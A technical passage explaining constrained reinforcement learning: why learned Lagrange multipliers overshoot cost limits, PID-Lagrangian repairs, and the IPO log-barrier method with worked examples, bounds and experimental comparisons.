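# Barrier, switching and state-augmentation alternatives to Lagrangian methods in constrained policy optimization

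## The constrained problem and how a learned multiplier causes violations

In constrained policy optimization, a branch of reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. The agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward and a cost. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The cost might measure collisions, wear on a robot's joints, or hours in which a house is too cold.

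Subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight is simple, but the right weight is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tried this on a simulated four-legged robot. With a weight of 1, the policy incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The usual remedy is to let the algorithm learn the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. However, the policy often breaks the cost limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

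Researchers have proposed three families of alternatives. Log-barrier methods add a term to the objective that falls to minus infinity as the policy's cost nears its limit. Switching methods take a step to improve reward when the cost is acceptable and a step to reduce cost when it is not. State-augmentation methods give the policy its remaining cost budget as an extra input. For each family, it matters whether the method avoids the delay and overshoot of a learned multiplier, and whether it reduces violations during training or only in the finished policy.

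### Rewards, costs and the limit

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At step t the agent is in state s_t and takes action a_t. It receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on s_t and a_t. Two averages describe a policy π:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ]  (expected reward)

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c_t ]  (expected cost)

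The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. When episodes have a fixed length, one can set γ = 1 and use plain totals. The task is then to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and its slack is d − J_C(π), the room it has left. Slack is positive inside the feasible set, zero on the boundary, and negative in violation. Much of the theory assumes that at least one policy has strictly positive slack, an assumption that goes by the name of Slater's condition.

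The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. A policy-gradient algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate how J changes with θ, and moves θ a short way in the direction that raises J. The policy after the k-th update is the k-th iterate, π_k. The algorithm collects its data by running π_k, so every iterate acts in the environment. If an iterate's expected cost exceeds d, that is a training-time violation, even if the final policy satisfies the constraint.

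Two policy-gradient algorithms recur in this literature. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximizes the estimated improvement at each update while capping the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities in its objective, so that moving the ratio outside a narrow band does not raise the objective further.

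### The multiplier and its two updates

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem by a function of the policy and a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. The policy is updated to maximize L, and λ is updated to minimize it. If the policy is over the limit, a higher λ makes L smaller, so λ goes up. If the policy is under the limit, λ goes down. CMDPs have a property called strong duality, which means that the saddle point of L, where no change to the policy alone can raise L and no change to λ alone can lower it, solves the original constrained problem. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property.

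A primal-dual algorithm looks for that point by taking small steps on both sides. With step sizes α and β it repeats

θ ← θ + α ∇_θ [ J(π_θ) − λ J_C(π_θ) ]

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C(π_θ) − d)).

The difficulty comes entirely from the second line. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus β times the sum of all past excesses over the limit, with slack counted as negative. So λ depends on the whole history of the policy's cost, and the present cost is only the latest term in the sum. The sum has barely begun to grow when the policy first crosses the limit, so λ is still too low, and it is at its largest when the policy comes back to the limit, so λ is then too high.

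Other features of training make the delay worse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the convergence proofs for these algorithms rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many violating iterates before the penalty takes full effect. The correct multiplier can also change as the agent learns new skills. Achiam and colleagues trained a primal-dual baseline on the four-legged robot, and its cost was roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because the correct multiplier had risen faster than the learned one could follow. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call the delay the "dual-lag effect" and describe how it causes unsafe behavior while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it has grown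 large.

### A ten-step example

A small example shows the effect without neural networks or noise. An episode has 10 identical steps. On each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and costs nothing, and a risky action, which earns reward 1 and costs 1. The limit is 2 per episode. Let x be the expected number of risky actions in an episode, anywhere from 0 to 10. Then J = x and J_C = x, and the Lagrangian is

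L(x, λ) = x − λ (x − 2).

The best feasible policy has x = 2, and the optimal multiplier is 1. At λ = 1 the penalty for a risky action exactly cancels its reward, so L equals 2 for every x. L increases towards x = 10 when λ is below 1 and towards x = 0 when λ is above 1. So even the optimal multiplier only removes the incentive to change x and does not hold the policy at the limit.

The derivative of L with respect to x is 1 − λ. With both step sizes at 0.1, the two updates become

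x ← x + 0.1 (1 − λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1 (x − 2)),

where the second line uses the new x. Training starts from a cautious policy, x = 0, with λ = 0.

| Update | x | λ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | start |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.00 | policy reaches the limit, price still zero |
| 36 | 3.00 | 1.08 | cost at its peak, price about right |
| 51 | 2.04 | 2.00 | cost nearly back at the limit, price at its peak |
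| 67 | 1.00 | 0.96 | cost at its lowest |
| 83 | 2.02 | 0.00 | the next cycle begins |

For the first 20 updates the policy has slack, λ stays at its floor, and x rises by 0.1 per update. x is still rising at that rate when it reaches the limit. The multiplier needs about 16 more updates to reach 1, and x rises throughout, to a peak of 3.00, which is 50% above the limit. By the time x has fallen back to the limit, λ is near 2 and drives the policy well below it, to x = 1.00, where the policy earns half the reward it could safely earn. A full cycle takes about 63 updates (2π divided by 0.1), and 31 of the 63 policies in it, those of updates 21 to 51, violate the limit. The average of x over the cycle is 2.00.

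The cycle does not die out. The Lagrangian can be rewritten as 2 − (λ − 1)(x − 2), which is, apart from a constant, the product of two deviations from the optimum. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that in this kind of game, alternating updates like those above stay at a roughly constant distance from the solution and never reach it, although the average of the iterates converges. If x and λ are instead updated simultaneously, each using the other's old value, the squared distance grows at every update by a factor of one plus the squared step size. In the example, that would widen each cycle by about 37 percent if λ could fall below 0. With the floor at λ = 0 in place, x peaks near 3.1 every time. Every gradient here is exact, so none of this comes from noisy estimates.

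The overshoot is close to the square root of α/β, so it depends on the step sizes. Quadrupling the multiplier step to 0.4 lowers the peak to 2.5 and halves the length of the cycle. Reducing the multiplier step to 0.01, which is nearer to what the convergence proofs assume, raises the peak of x to about 5.2. Stooke and colleagues observed the same dependence in simulated robots. As they raised the multiplier's step size, the cost oscillations became smaller and faster and finally disappeared. But returns also fell, because a fast multiplier reacts to the noise in each batch of episodes and swings between its extremes.

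A neural-network policy is more complicated than the single number in this example, and curvature in the objective can damp the cycle. The example isolates the behavior that the update rule produces by itself.

### Four meanings of "satisfies the constraint"

Whether the primal-dual run above "satisfies the constraint" depends on which of at least four common definitions one uses. Papers do not always make clear which definition they have proved or measured.

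| Satisfied by | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| the final policy | J_C(π_K) ≤ d for the last iterate K | a matter of luck: x = 3.00 after 36 updates, 1.00 after 67 |
| the average over iterates | the mean of J_C(π_k) over all k is at most d | yes |
| every iterate | J_C(π_k) ≤ d for each k | no, about half the iterates violate |
| every episode | total cost at most d with probability one | no, not even at x = 2 |

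The average over iterates is the weakest safeguard during training. Müller and colleagues explain the problem as error cancellation. When J_C(π_k) − d is summed over all updates, a cautious iterate contributes a negative term that can offset a violation elsewhere. If policies alternate between too safe and too risky, the sum can be zero even though every second episode uses an unsafe policy. They distinguish weak regret, which adds the terms with their signs, from strong regret, which adds only the positive parts. In the example, the weak sum over one cycle is practically zero, while the strong sum keeps growing by 20 risky actions per cycle.

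The cautious start hides the overshoot even more. The first 20 policies take 21 fewer risky actions in total than the limit allows, and the overshoot that follows uses up 20 of these. A plot of the running average of x, counted from the first policy, would therefore approach the limit of 2 from below and never cross it.

An averaged guarantee can still be used to build a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored iterates at random before each episode and meets the limit in expectation. This helps only after training, and only if training could take place in a simulator where violations do no harm. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, compared the guarantees of seven policy-gradient algorithms. Five bound only the average violation, one gives a guarantee for the last iterate, and one, which uses a log barrier, keeps every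 iterate feasible with high probability.

Many users who train in simulation want the final policy to satisfy the constraints. Ordinary primal-dual updates don't guarantee this, because they can cycle and training may stop anywhere in the cycle. In a small experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), oscillation left the last policy of a standard primal-dual method in violation. One theoretical remedy adds a little curvature to the Lagrangian so that the policy and the multiplier converge instead of cycling. Müller and colleagues do this with a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier. Theirs was the first primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation therefore goes to zero, even when episodes that satisfy the constraints can't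 offset those that violate them. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it still allows violations early in training.

When an agent learns in the real world, every policy iterate needs to satisfy the constraints. Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration this way, and Stooke and colleagues formulate their learning problem with the constraint applied to every policy up to the current one.

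An almost-sure constraint, which limits the cost of every episode, is stricter still, because the standard CMDP limits only the expected cost J_C. A policy that chooses the risky action with probability 0.2 on each of the 10 steps has x = 2 and is feasible, yet it takes three or more risky actions in about 32 percent of episodes. A policy that takes a risky action on the first two steps and never again earns the same reward and never exceeds the limit, but its choices must depend on how much of the limit it has already used.

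If every training episode stays within the limit, so does every iterate, and if every iterate does, so do the average and the final policy. But an iterate can stay within the limit even when some of its episodes exceed it, and the average or the final policy can do so even when some iterates don't.

### A limit that no policy can meet

Besides oscillating, a multiplier can fail by rising to its cap. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heat pump controllers for a simulated house in Brussels to use as little electricity as possible. The constraint cost at each 15-minute step was the number of degrees by which the room lay outside a comfort band, and the limit was zero. They ran two Lagrangian learners, based on the common continuous-control algorithms SAC and DDPG, with five random seeds each, and capped the multiplier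 at 100. It ended at the cap in all ten runs.

The multiplier never decreases because the limit d is zero and the cost is never negative, so J_C − d cannot be negative. Every policy also has some positive expected cost, because an episode can begin with the room already outside the comfort band and the plant can heat but not cool. At the end of training, the estimated violation was still positive in every run, between 1.8 and 5.3 for the DDPG-based learner and between 15.5 and 20.1 for the SAC-based one.

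The result was a fixed penalty of 100, a cap the experimenters had chosen as a safeguard. It was fifty times the largest weight in their main comparison with ordinary weighted rewards. Compared with the same algorithms at that largest weight, the SAC-based learner used 33 percent more energy and reduced discomfort by 43 percent, while the DDPG-based learner used 30 percent more energy and reduced discomfort by 11 percent. Liebeskind and colleagues note that the energy difference depends on the cap.

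These percentages come from one house in one climate and may not carry over to other buildings, but the mechanism does, because it follows from the update rule alone. It also fits the theory. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Müller and colleagues use the bound that the optimal multiplier is at most the number of steps in an episode divided by the slack of some strictly feasible policy. In the ten-step example, the policy x = 0 has slack 2, so the bound is 10/2 = 5, and the optimal multiplier is 1. In the Brussels house, no policy has positive slack, so the bound does not apply, and the multiplier has no finite value at which to settle. A limit above zero would give the multiplier such a value, but Liebeskind and colleagues observe that this would be a different requirement.

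### Repairing the update with a better controller

The most influential fix keeps the multiplier but changes its update rule. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the usual update is a form of integral control, which sets a controller's output in proportion to the accumulated error. In their experiments, cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. In the ten-step example, λ likewise peaks about 16 updates after x in a cycle of 63.

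Industrial controllers rarely rely on the integral alone. They add a term proportional to the present error and a term for its rate of change, which gives PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). In PID-Lagrangian control the multiplier is recomputed after each batch of episodes as follows, where J_C,prev stands for the cost measured one update earlier:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)

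λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The proportional term K_P Δ raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and its contribution shrinks as the cost comes back down. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even below the limit, so it can slow the approach. It is zero when the cost is falling, so that it doesn't delay recovery. The integral term is still needed because it is the only one that can keep the multiplier above zero once the cost stays exactly at the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's combined gradient by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause an excessively large policy step.

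In the ten-step example, K_I = 0.1 reproduces the cycle above. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 lowers the first peak from 3.00 to about 2.55. The policy then dips to about 1.9 and settles at 2 instead of cycling endlessly. The first overshoot remains and lasts about 35 updates.

A controller of this kind must overshoot if its integral starts at zero. The policy can settle at the limit only if λ equals 1, and once it has settled, only the integral term contributes to λ. With K_I = 0.1, the integral must reach 10, and it grows only while the cost is above the limit. The policies run during training must therefore exceed the limit by a total of at least 10 risky actions, whatever the values of K_P and K_D. They exceed it by 20 in every cycle without the proportional term, and by about 11.5 in the first overshoot with K_P = 1, after which further violations add very little.

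A larger K_I reduces that minimum but risks the noisy, reward-destroying swings already described. Starting with a high multiplier also avoids the overshoot. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 for their primal-dual baseline on simple tasks, the policies respected the limit, but the return could be substantially lower.

Work on better multiplier updates continues. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and treats the classic and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognized problem even for methods with a single multiplier, six years after PID multiplier updates appeared. Damping can also reduce reward. In the small experiment in *Last-Iterate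 Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, PID control hardly oscillated, but its policy was far from optimal.

All of these methods carry information about past violations from one update to the next. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in place of their primal-dual baseline, instead computes a new multiplier at each update from a local approximation of the constrained problem around the current policy.

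## Interior-point Policy Optimization: adding a log barrier to the objective

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) also carries no multiplier from one update to the next, and its calculation is simpler than CPO's. IPO (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds a log barrier to PPO's objective for each constraint and otherwise leaves PPO unchanged. Each barrier is a small weight times the logarithm of the constraint's slack. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) had already added a log barrier to PPO, but used it to limit how far the policy could move in one update, not to constrain a safety cost.

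### From an infinite penalty to a logarithm

In principle, a penalty can turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one without changing its solution. The ideal penalty is

I(π) = 0 if J_C(π) ≤ d

I(π) = −∞ if J_C(π) > d,

and the task becomes to maximize J(π) + I(π). Every policy over the limit scores minus infinity, so the policies within the limit compete on reward alone. Gradient methods cannot use this objective, however. The penalty is flat right up to the limit, so the gradient contains no sign that the limit is near, and beyond the limit there is no gradient at all.

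Liu and colleagues therefore approximate the ideal penalty with a smooth function,

φ(π) = (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)),

where t is a positive constant that the user picks before training. The factor 1/t is the barrier weight μ. As the slack d − J_C shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity. A larger t makes the function flatter inside the limit and confines the steep part to a thinner strip next to it. At a slack of 0.1, for instance, the barrier subtracts 0.115 from the objective when t = 20 and 0.046 when t = 50.

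The approximation differs from the ideal in two ways. Inside the limit, φ is zero only where the slack is exactly 1, and a larger slack adds a small bonus (0.035 at a slack of 2, with t = 20). φ is undefined outside the limit because a negative number has no real logarithm, so the method needs a starting policy with positive slack or an extra rule for policies without it.

### The full objective and the training loop

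PPO's clipped objective combines the ratio ρ_k of new to old probability for each action k in a batch with the action's advantage A_k, which measures how much better it was than the policy's average behavior in the same state. PPO maximizes the batch average

L_CLIP(θ) = mean of min( ρ_k A_k, clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_k ),

where clip cuts the ratio off outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With m constraints, IPO maximizes

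L_IPO(θ) = L_CLIP(θ) + Σᵢ (1/t) log(dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(π_θ)).

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the observations, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Compute the advantages and the average value of each constrained cost from this batch.
3. Move θ along the gradient of L_IPO with a standard optimizer such as Adam.

The clip width and t stay fixed. IPO updates no multiplier and needs only first derivatives, whereas CPO also uses second derivatives.

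IPO uses a single value of t and takes gradient steps on the resulting objective. The textbook barrier method in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* is more elaborate. It starts from a strictly feasible point and a modest t, solves the barrier problem, multiplies t by a factor such as 10 or 20, and solves again from the point just found. It stops when m/t falls below the desired accuracy. The method works in stages because, as Zeng and Zhang explain, the optimum of a barrier problem becomes harder to find as the barrier weight shrinks.

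### A multiplier set by formula

The gradient of reward plus barrier, for one constraint, is

∇J − [ μ / (d − J_C) ] ∇J_C.

The policy gradient in a Lagrangian method is ∇J − λ ∇J_C. The log-barrier gradient has the same form, with μ divided by the slack in place of λ, so this quotient is the barrier's implied multiplier. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same comparison and calls the log barrier and the Lagrangian "intrinsically connected".

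A barrier method still weighs cost against reward, but it does not learn the weight. Unlike the running sum in a primal-dual method, the implied multiplier depends only on the current slack, so it cannot lag when the policy's cost rises or falls.

The ten-step example, with reward x, cost x and a limit of 2, shows the difference. With t = 20, the barrier objective is

x + 0.05 log(2 − x),

and the implied multiplier is 0.05/(2 − x).

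| x | Slack | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 5 |

The derivative of the objective, 1 − μ/(2 − x), is zero where the slack equals μ, so the barrier optimum is x = 2 − μ, or 1.95 for t = 20. The implied multiplier there is 0.05/0.05 = 1, the same as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. It reaches 1 before the policy arrives at the limit, whereas the learned multiplier reached 1 only after the policy had passed the limit.

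The barrier also keeps the policy at x = 1.95, which a fixed multiplier of 1 cannot do. The implied multiplier rises above 1 when x exceeds 1.95 and falls below 1 when x drops below it, and both changes push x back toward 1.95.

With exact gradients and the earlier step size of 0.1, x rises from 0 to a peak of 1.96 after 22 updates, then oscillates slightly around 1.95. The primal-dual run peaked at 3.00. This result depends on the step being small enough for the barrier. With t = 50 and the same step size, the 21st update moves x to 2.006, where the barrier is undefined. Errors in the estimated cost increase this risk.

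### The bound of m/t on lost reward

The policy that maximizes the barrier objective earns slightly less reward than the constraint limit allows. Liu and colleagues bound this gap with an argument from convex optimization, which Boyd and Vandenberghe also give. The version here replaces L_CLIP with the expected reward J.

Let π* be the optimum of the barrier problem, and let sᵢ = dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(π*) be its slack in constraint i. At the optimum the gradient is zero:

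∇J(π*) − Σᵢ (μ/sᵢ) ∇J_Cᵢ(π*) = 0.

Now set λᵢ = μ/sᵢ. The equation then says that π* is a stationary point of the Lagrangian with these multipliers. Suppose that π* is also its maximum. The highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is then

J(π*) + Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ = J(π*) + Σᵢ (μ/sᵢ) sᵢ = J(π*) + mμ.

For any nonnegative multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best feasible reward J_best, because a feasible policy has no excess cost for the multipliers to penalize. Therefore

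J_best − J(π*) ≤ mμ = m/t.

The slacks cancel, so the bound depends only on the number of constraints and on t. In the example, the best feasible reward is 2 and the barrier optimum gives 1.95, so the loss of 0.05 equals the bound of 1/20. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) used the same implied multiplier to derive a bound of 1/t for a barrier-based update with one constraint.

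The derivation also shows why some loss is unavoidable at a fixed t. At an exact solution of the constrained problem, either the slack or the multiplier is zero, so their product is zero. At a barrier optimum the product is always μ, so the policy can never use its whole allowance. The textbook method removes this bias by raising t in stages. IPO keeps the bias, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) cites it as a practical example of the bias that a fixed penalty introduces.

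### Where the proof needs convexity

The word "suppose" in the derivation hides a gap. Liu and colleagues infer from a zero gradient that the policy parameters optimize the Lagrangian. This inference is valid in a convex problem, and Boyd and Vandenberghe assume convexity at the outset. But reward and cost are generally not convex or concave functions of a neural network's parameters, so the gradient can be zero far from any optimum.

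*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a small example without a safety constraint. An agent is in one of two states, left or right, and chooses at each step where to be next. The reward is −1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and −2 for switching, and the agent maximizes the total. The policy has one parameter θ, the probability of choosing right in either state. This policy class includes the best policy, θ = 1, but gradient ascent from a small θ ends at θ = 0, where the agent stays on the left and receives −1 at every step.

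With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the expected total is 1 at θ = 1 and 10.5 at θ = 0. It peaks at about 13.3 near θ = 0.32, which is the worst policy in the class, and the gradient there is zero. If every policy meets a safety constraint with the same slack, the barrier term is constant and does not affect the gradient. With t = 20, the m/t bound would place the result within 0.05 of the optimum, but a run that starts below θ = 0.32 ends 9.5 away from it, whatever the value of t.

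One could reply that the theorem concerns the true optimum of the barrier objective and not whatever point training happens to reach. Convexity matters there too. Suppose an agent has only two policies to choose from and t is again 20:

- Policy A earns no reward and has a slack of 2. Its barrier score is 0 + 0.05 log 2, or about 0.035.
- Policy B earns 0.3 and has a slack of 0.002. Its barrier score is 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.002, or about −0.011.

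A has the higher score, so the barrier optimum is A, which earns 0.3 less reward than B, a loss six times the bound. If the agent can also choose randomly between A and B before each episode, the best mixture uses B about 83 percent of the time and loses just under 0.05, which is within the bound. The inequality assumes that such mixtures are available, but a neural network of a given size cannot, in general, represent every mixture of its policies.

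The bound does hold when the problem has finitely many states and actions and the agent can use every possible policy. One can then describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, so the barrier problem is concave. For unconstrained problems of this type, Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is a global optimum as long as the starting states cover the problem well enough.

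Some results extend to neural networks, but only under further conditions and again without safety constraints. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that a stationary point is nearly optimal if a very wide two-layer network can approximate a certain function well. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) notes that nonlinear function approximation generally destroys the convexity-like property that holds with finitely many states. Its result instead requires a sufficiently expressive network.

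For the log barrier itself, Ni and Kamgarpour proved a bound with the missing pieces written out. In the notation used here, the lost reward is at most

mμ + [ √ε_bias / (1 − γ) ] (1 + Σᵢ μ/sᵢ) + K ‖∇B‖.

The first term is IPO's m/t. The second term grows with the implied multipliers μ/sᵢ and contains ε_bias, which measures how poorly the policy class can represent the advantages. The third term contains ∇B, the gradient of the barrier objective, so it vanishes once training reaches a stationary point. The constant K is finite only if the policy stays random enough, and softmax policies violate this condition as they become deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously proved a tight convergence guarantee for log-barrier policy gradients in a CMDP.

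Even where the convexity step is sound, IPO's theorem only compares two solutions of a local problem. Its optimal value is that of the clipped objective L_CLIP, which PPO rebuilds from each new batch as a local substitute for the reward. The theorem does not bound the distance between the final policy and the best policy in the CMDP, and it does not cover the cost of the intermediate policies.

### The experiments of 2019

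Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on a grid world. They constrained the discounted total cost in some comparisons and the mean cost per step in others.

| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | Limit on discounted cost | Limit on mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | collecting 2 apples | collecting any of 8 bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | running counter-clockwise along a circle | leaving a smaller safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
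| HalfCheetah-Safe | running on two legs | exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover | reaching a corner in few steps | falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

The IPO paper runs every experiment with ten random seeds and plots the average. It compares IPO with CPO and the primal-dual method PDO. It gives PDO the same clipped objective as IPO so that the two differ only in how they treat the constraint. It also plots PPO and TRPO without any constraint, for reference.

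With limits on discounted cost, IPO reached a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO on the three MuJoCo tasks. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it had met the limit. PDO's final policy on Point-Gather was as good as IPO's, although its performance varied widely during training. On Point-Circle, PDO did worst of all, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poor initial multiplier and learning rate, both 0.01. On HalfCheetah-Safe, it stayed under the limit but earned the lowest reward.

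The barrier needs only an estimate of the constrained quantity and its gradient, so it is easy to constrain a mean instead of a discounted total. Liu and colleagues left CPO out of this comparison because CPO does not support constraints on means. IPO met the limits on all three tasks. PDO's final policy exceeded the limit on Point-Gather, and its results again varied more than IPO's during training.

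One experiment raised the Point-Gather cost limit from 0.1 to 1. Both IPO and CPO then earned almost as much reward as the corresponding unconstrained algorithms, so the limit no longer restricted the reward. IPO ended near 0.25 bombs per episode, while CPO ended near 1, more than the roughly 0.8 that a randomly initialized policy collected.

The implied multiplier explains the direction of this difference. It is small when there is plenty of slack but never zero. With t = 20 and a slack of 0.75, the penalty would still be about 0.07 per bomb, enough to favor the safer of two policies with equal reward. CPO gives no incentive to reduce a cost that is already under the limit. Both algorithms solved the problem as posed, since a CMDP assigns no value to unused slack, but most designers would prefer the policy that hits fewer bombs for the same number of apples. The same penalty reduces reward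 when safety and reward conflict, as at x = 1.95 in the ten-step example.

A random policy collects 0.8 bombs, well above the limit of 0.1 in the main Point-Gather experiment, so those runs presumably began with an infeasible policy. The barrier is undefined for such a policy, and the published algorithm has no step for that case.

Liu and colleagues also tested IPO on two variants of Point-Gather. The first added a second kind of hazard, mines, with its own limit. This second constraint adds another logarithm to the objective and doubles the theoretical bound to 2/t. IPO met both limits in all three settings tested, the strictest of which allowed an average of 0.04 bombs and 0.06 mines per episode. The other variant added random noise to the effects of the agent's actions, and IPO still converged to a satisfactory policy at a noise variance of 0.5.

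These comparisons are mostly learning curves, which show where the average run ended and roughly how it got there. Liu and colleagues did not total the violations during training or report how many iterates exceeded the limit. An average over ten seeds can also be below the limit while several of the runs are above it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for IPO's final policies than for its safety during learning.

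### Choosing t

IPO replaces the two settings of a learned multiplier, its initial value and its step size, with the single constant t. Liu and colleagues tested how sensitive PDO and IPO are to these settings on Point-Gather. Raising PDO's initial multiplier from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the results considerably, and separately lowering its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 slowed convergence. In IPO, a larger t consistently led to higher reward, higher cost and slower convergence.

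Reward and cost both rise with t, so a user can find a suitable value by binary search. The user starts t at a large number N, trains, then lowers t if the cost exceeds the limit and raises it otherwise. The search takes about log N trials. Liu and colleagues started t at the highest discounted reward attainable in the task and needed only a few trials. They kept the same t for a task even when they changed the cost limit.

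The formula for the barrier supports part of this claim. Changing the units of the cost multiplies the slack by a constant, which only adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves the gradient unchanged. A learned multiplier, by contrast, would need rescaling. The units of the reward do matter, because the bound of m/t is measured in them. A loss of 0.05 is minor if the agent's return is in the thousands but serious if it is 0.1.

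In the noise-free example, however, every positive t leads to a feasible policy, since x = 2 − 1/t is always below 2. Searching for a t that satisfies the constraint makes sense only if some values fail in practice. Each trial is a training run, and trials with too large a t break the limit. If the agent trains in a simulator, the search uses only computing time. If it learns in the real world, some of the violations that would occur while adjusting a multiplier within one run occur instead while adjusting t across runs.

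In a recent comparison, IPO exceeded the cost limit more often than the original experiments suggest. Belouadah and colleagues tested it on nine simulated robot tasks using OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. Averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, IPO's cost exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, by 0.6 to 9.7. PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier exceeded it on four. On a hopping task, IPO ended with a cost of 27.1 and a return of 186, compared with returns of 607 for PPO with a learned multiplier and 1,692 for the new method they proposed. The results come from one implementation, and a different t or step size might have improved them. But they concern policies at the end of training, when IPO had performed best in the original experiments.

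## Keeping every barrier iterate feasible when costs are estimated

A log barrier alone does not stop a policy from crossing the cost limit. A single long step can carry the policy past it, as in the ten-step example with t = 50, where one update moved x to 2.006. The algorithm also has to estimate the slack from a batch of episodes, and close to the limit the estimation error can exceed the slack.

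### How sampling noise reaches the implied multiplier

With t = 20, training in the ten-step example should settle at x = 1.95, where the slack is 0.05. Suppose the policy chooses the risky action independently with probability 0.195 on each step. The number of risky actions in an episode then has a variance of 10 × 0.195 × 0.805, or about 1.57, and a standard deviation of about 1.25. The average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.125, 2.5 times the slack.

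The barrier gradient divides μ = 0.05 by the estimated slack, so the error passes directly into the weight on cost:

| Risky actions in 100 episodes | Estimated slack | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 195 (the expected number) | 0.05 | 1 |
| 199 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 200 | 0 | undefined |
| 205 | −0.05 | −1 |

In about 36 percent of batches, the agent takes 200 or more risky actions, so the logarithm is undefined. A program that computes only the gradient would usually run without an error, because dividing by a negative slack gives an ordinary number. But that number has the wrong sign, so the update pushes the policy toward higher cost when the estimated cost is already over the limit.

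A learned multiplier is much less sensitive to this noise. With the earlier step size of 0.1, an error of 0.125 in the measured cost changes λ by only 0.0125, and errors from different batches partly cancel in the running sum. The barrier's multiplier uses only the latest batch, so it has no lag but does not average out the noise.

Larger batches reduce the estimation error slowly. For the slack at x = 1.95 to equal three standard errors, a batch must contain about 5,650 episodes. Even then, an estimate that is off by one standard error changes the implied multiplier from 1 to 0.75 or 1.5. A smaller barrier weight makes the problem worse because it brings the policy closer to the limit. At t = 100, the slack at the barrier optimum is 0.01, and a batch needs about 143,000 episodes for that slack to equal three standard errors.

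### A step that uses at most half the slack

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) deals with both the finite step and the noisy slack. Its algorithm, LB-SGD, applies stochastic gradient descent to a log barrier and adjusts the step size at every update. LB-SGD is a general method for problems with unknown constraints that every point it tries must satisfy. In reinforcement learning, each point is a setting of the policy's parameters.

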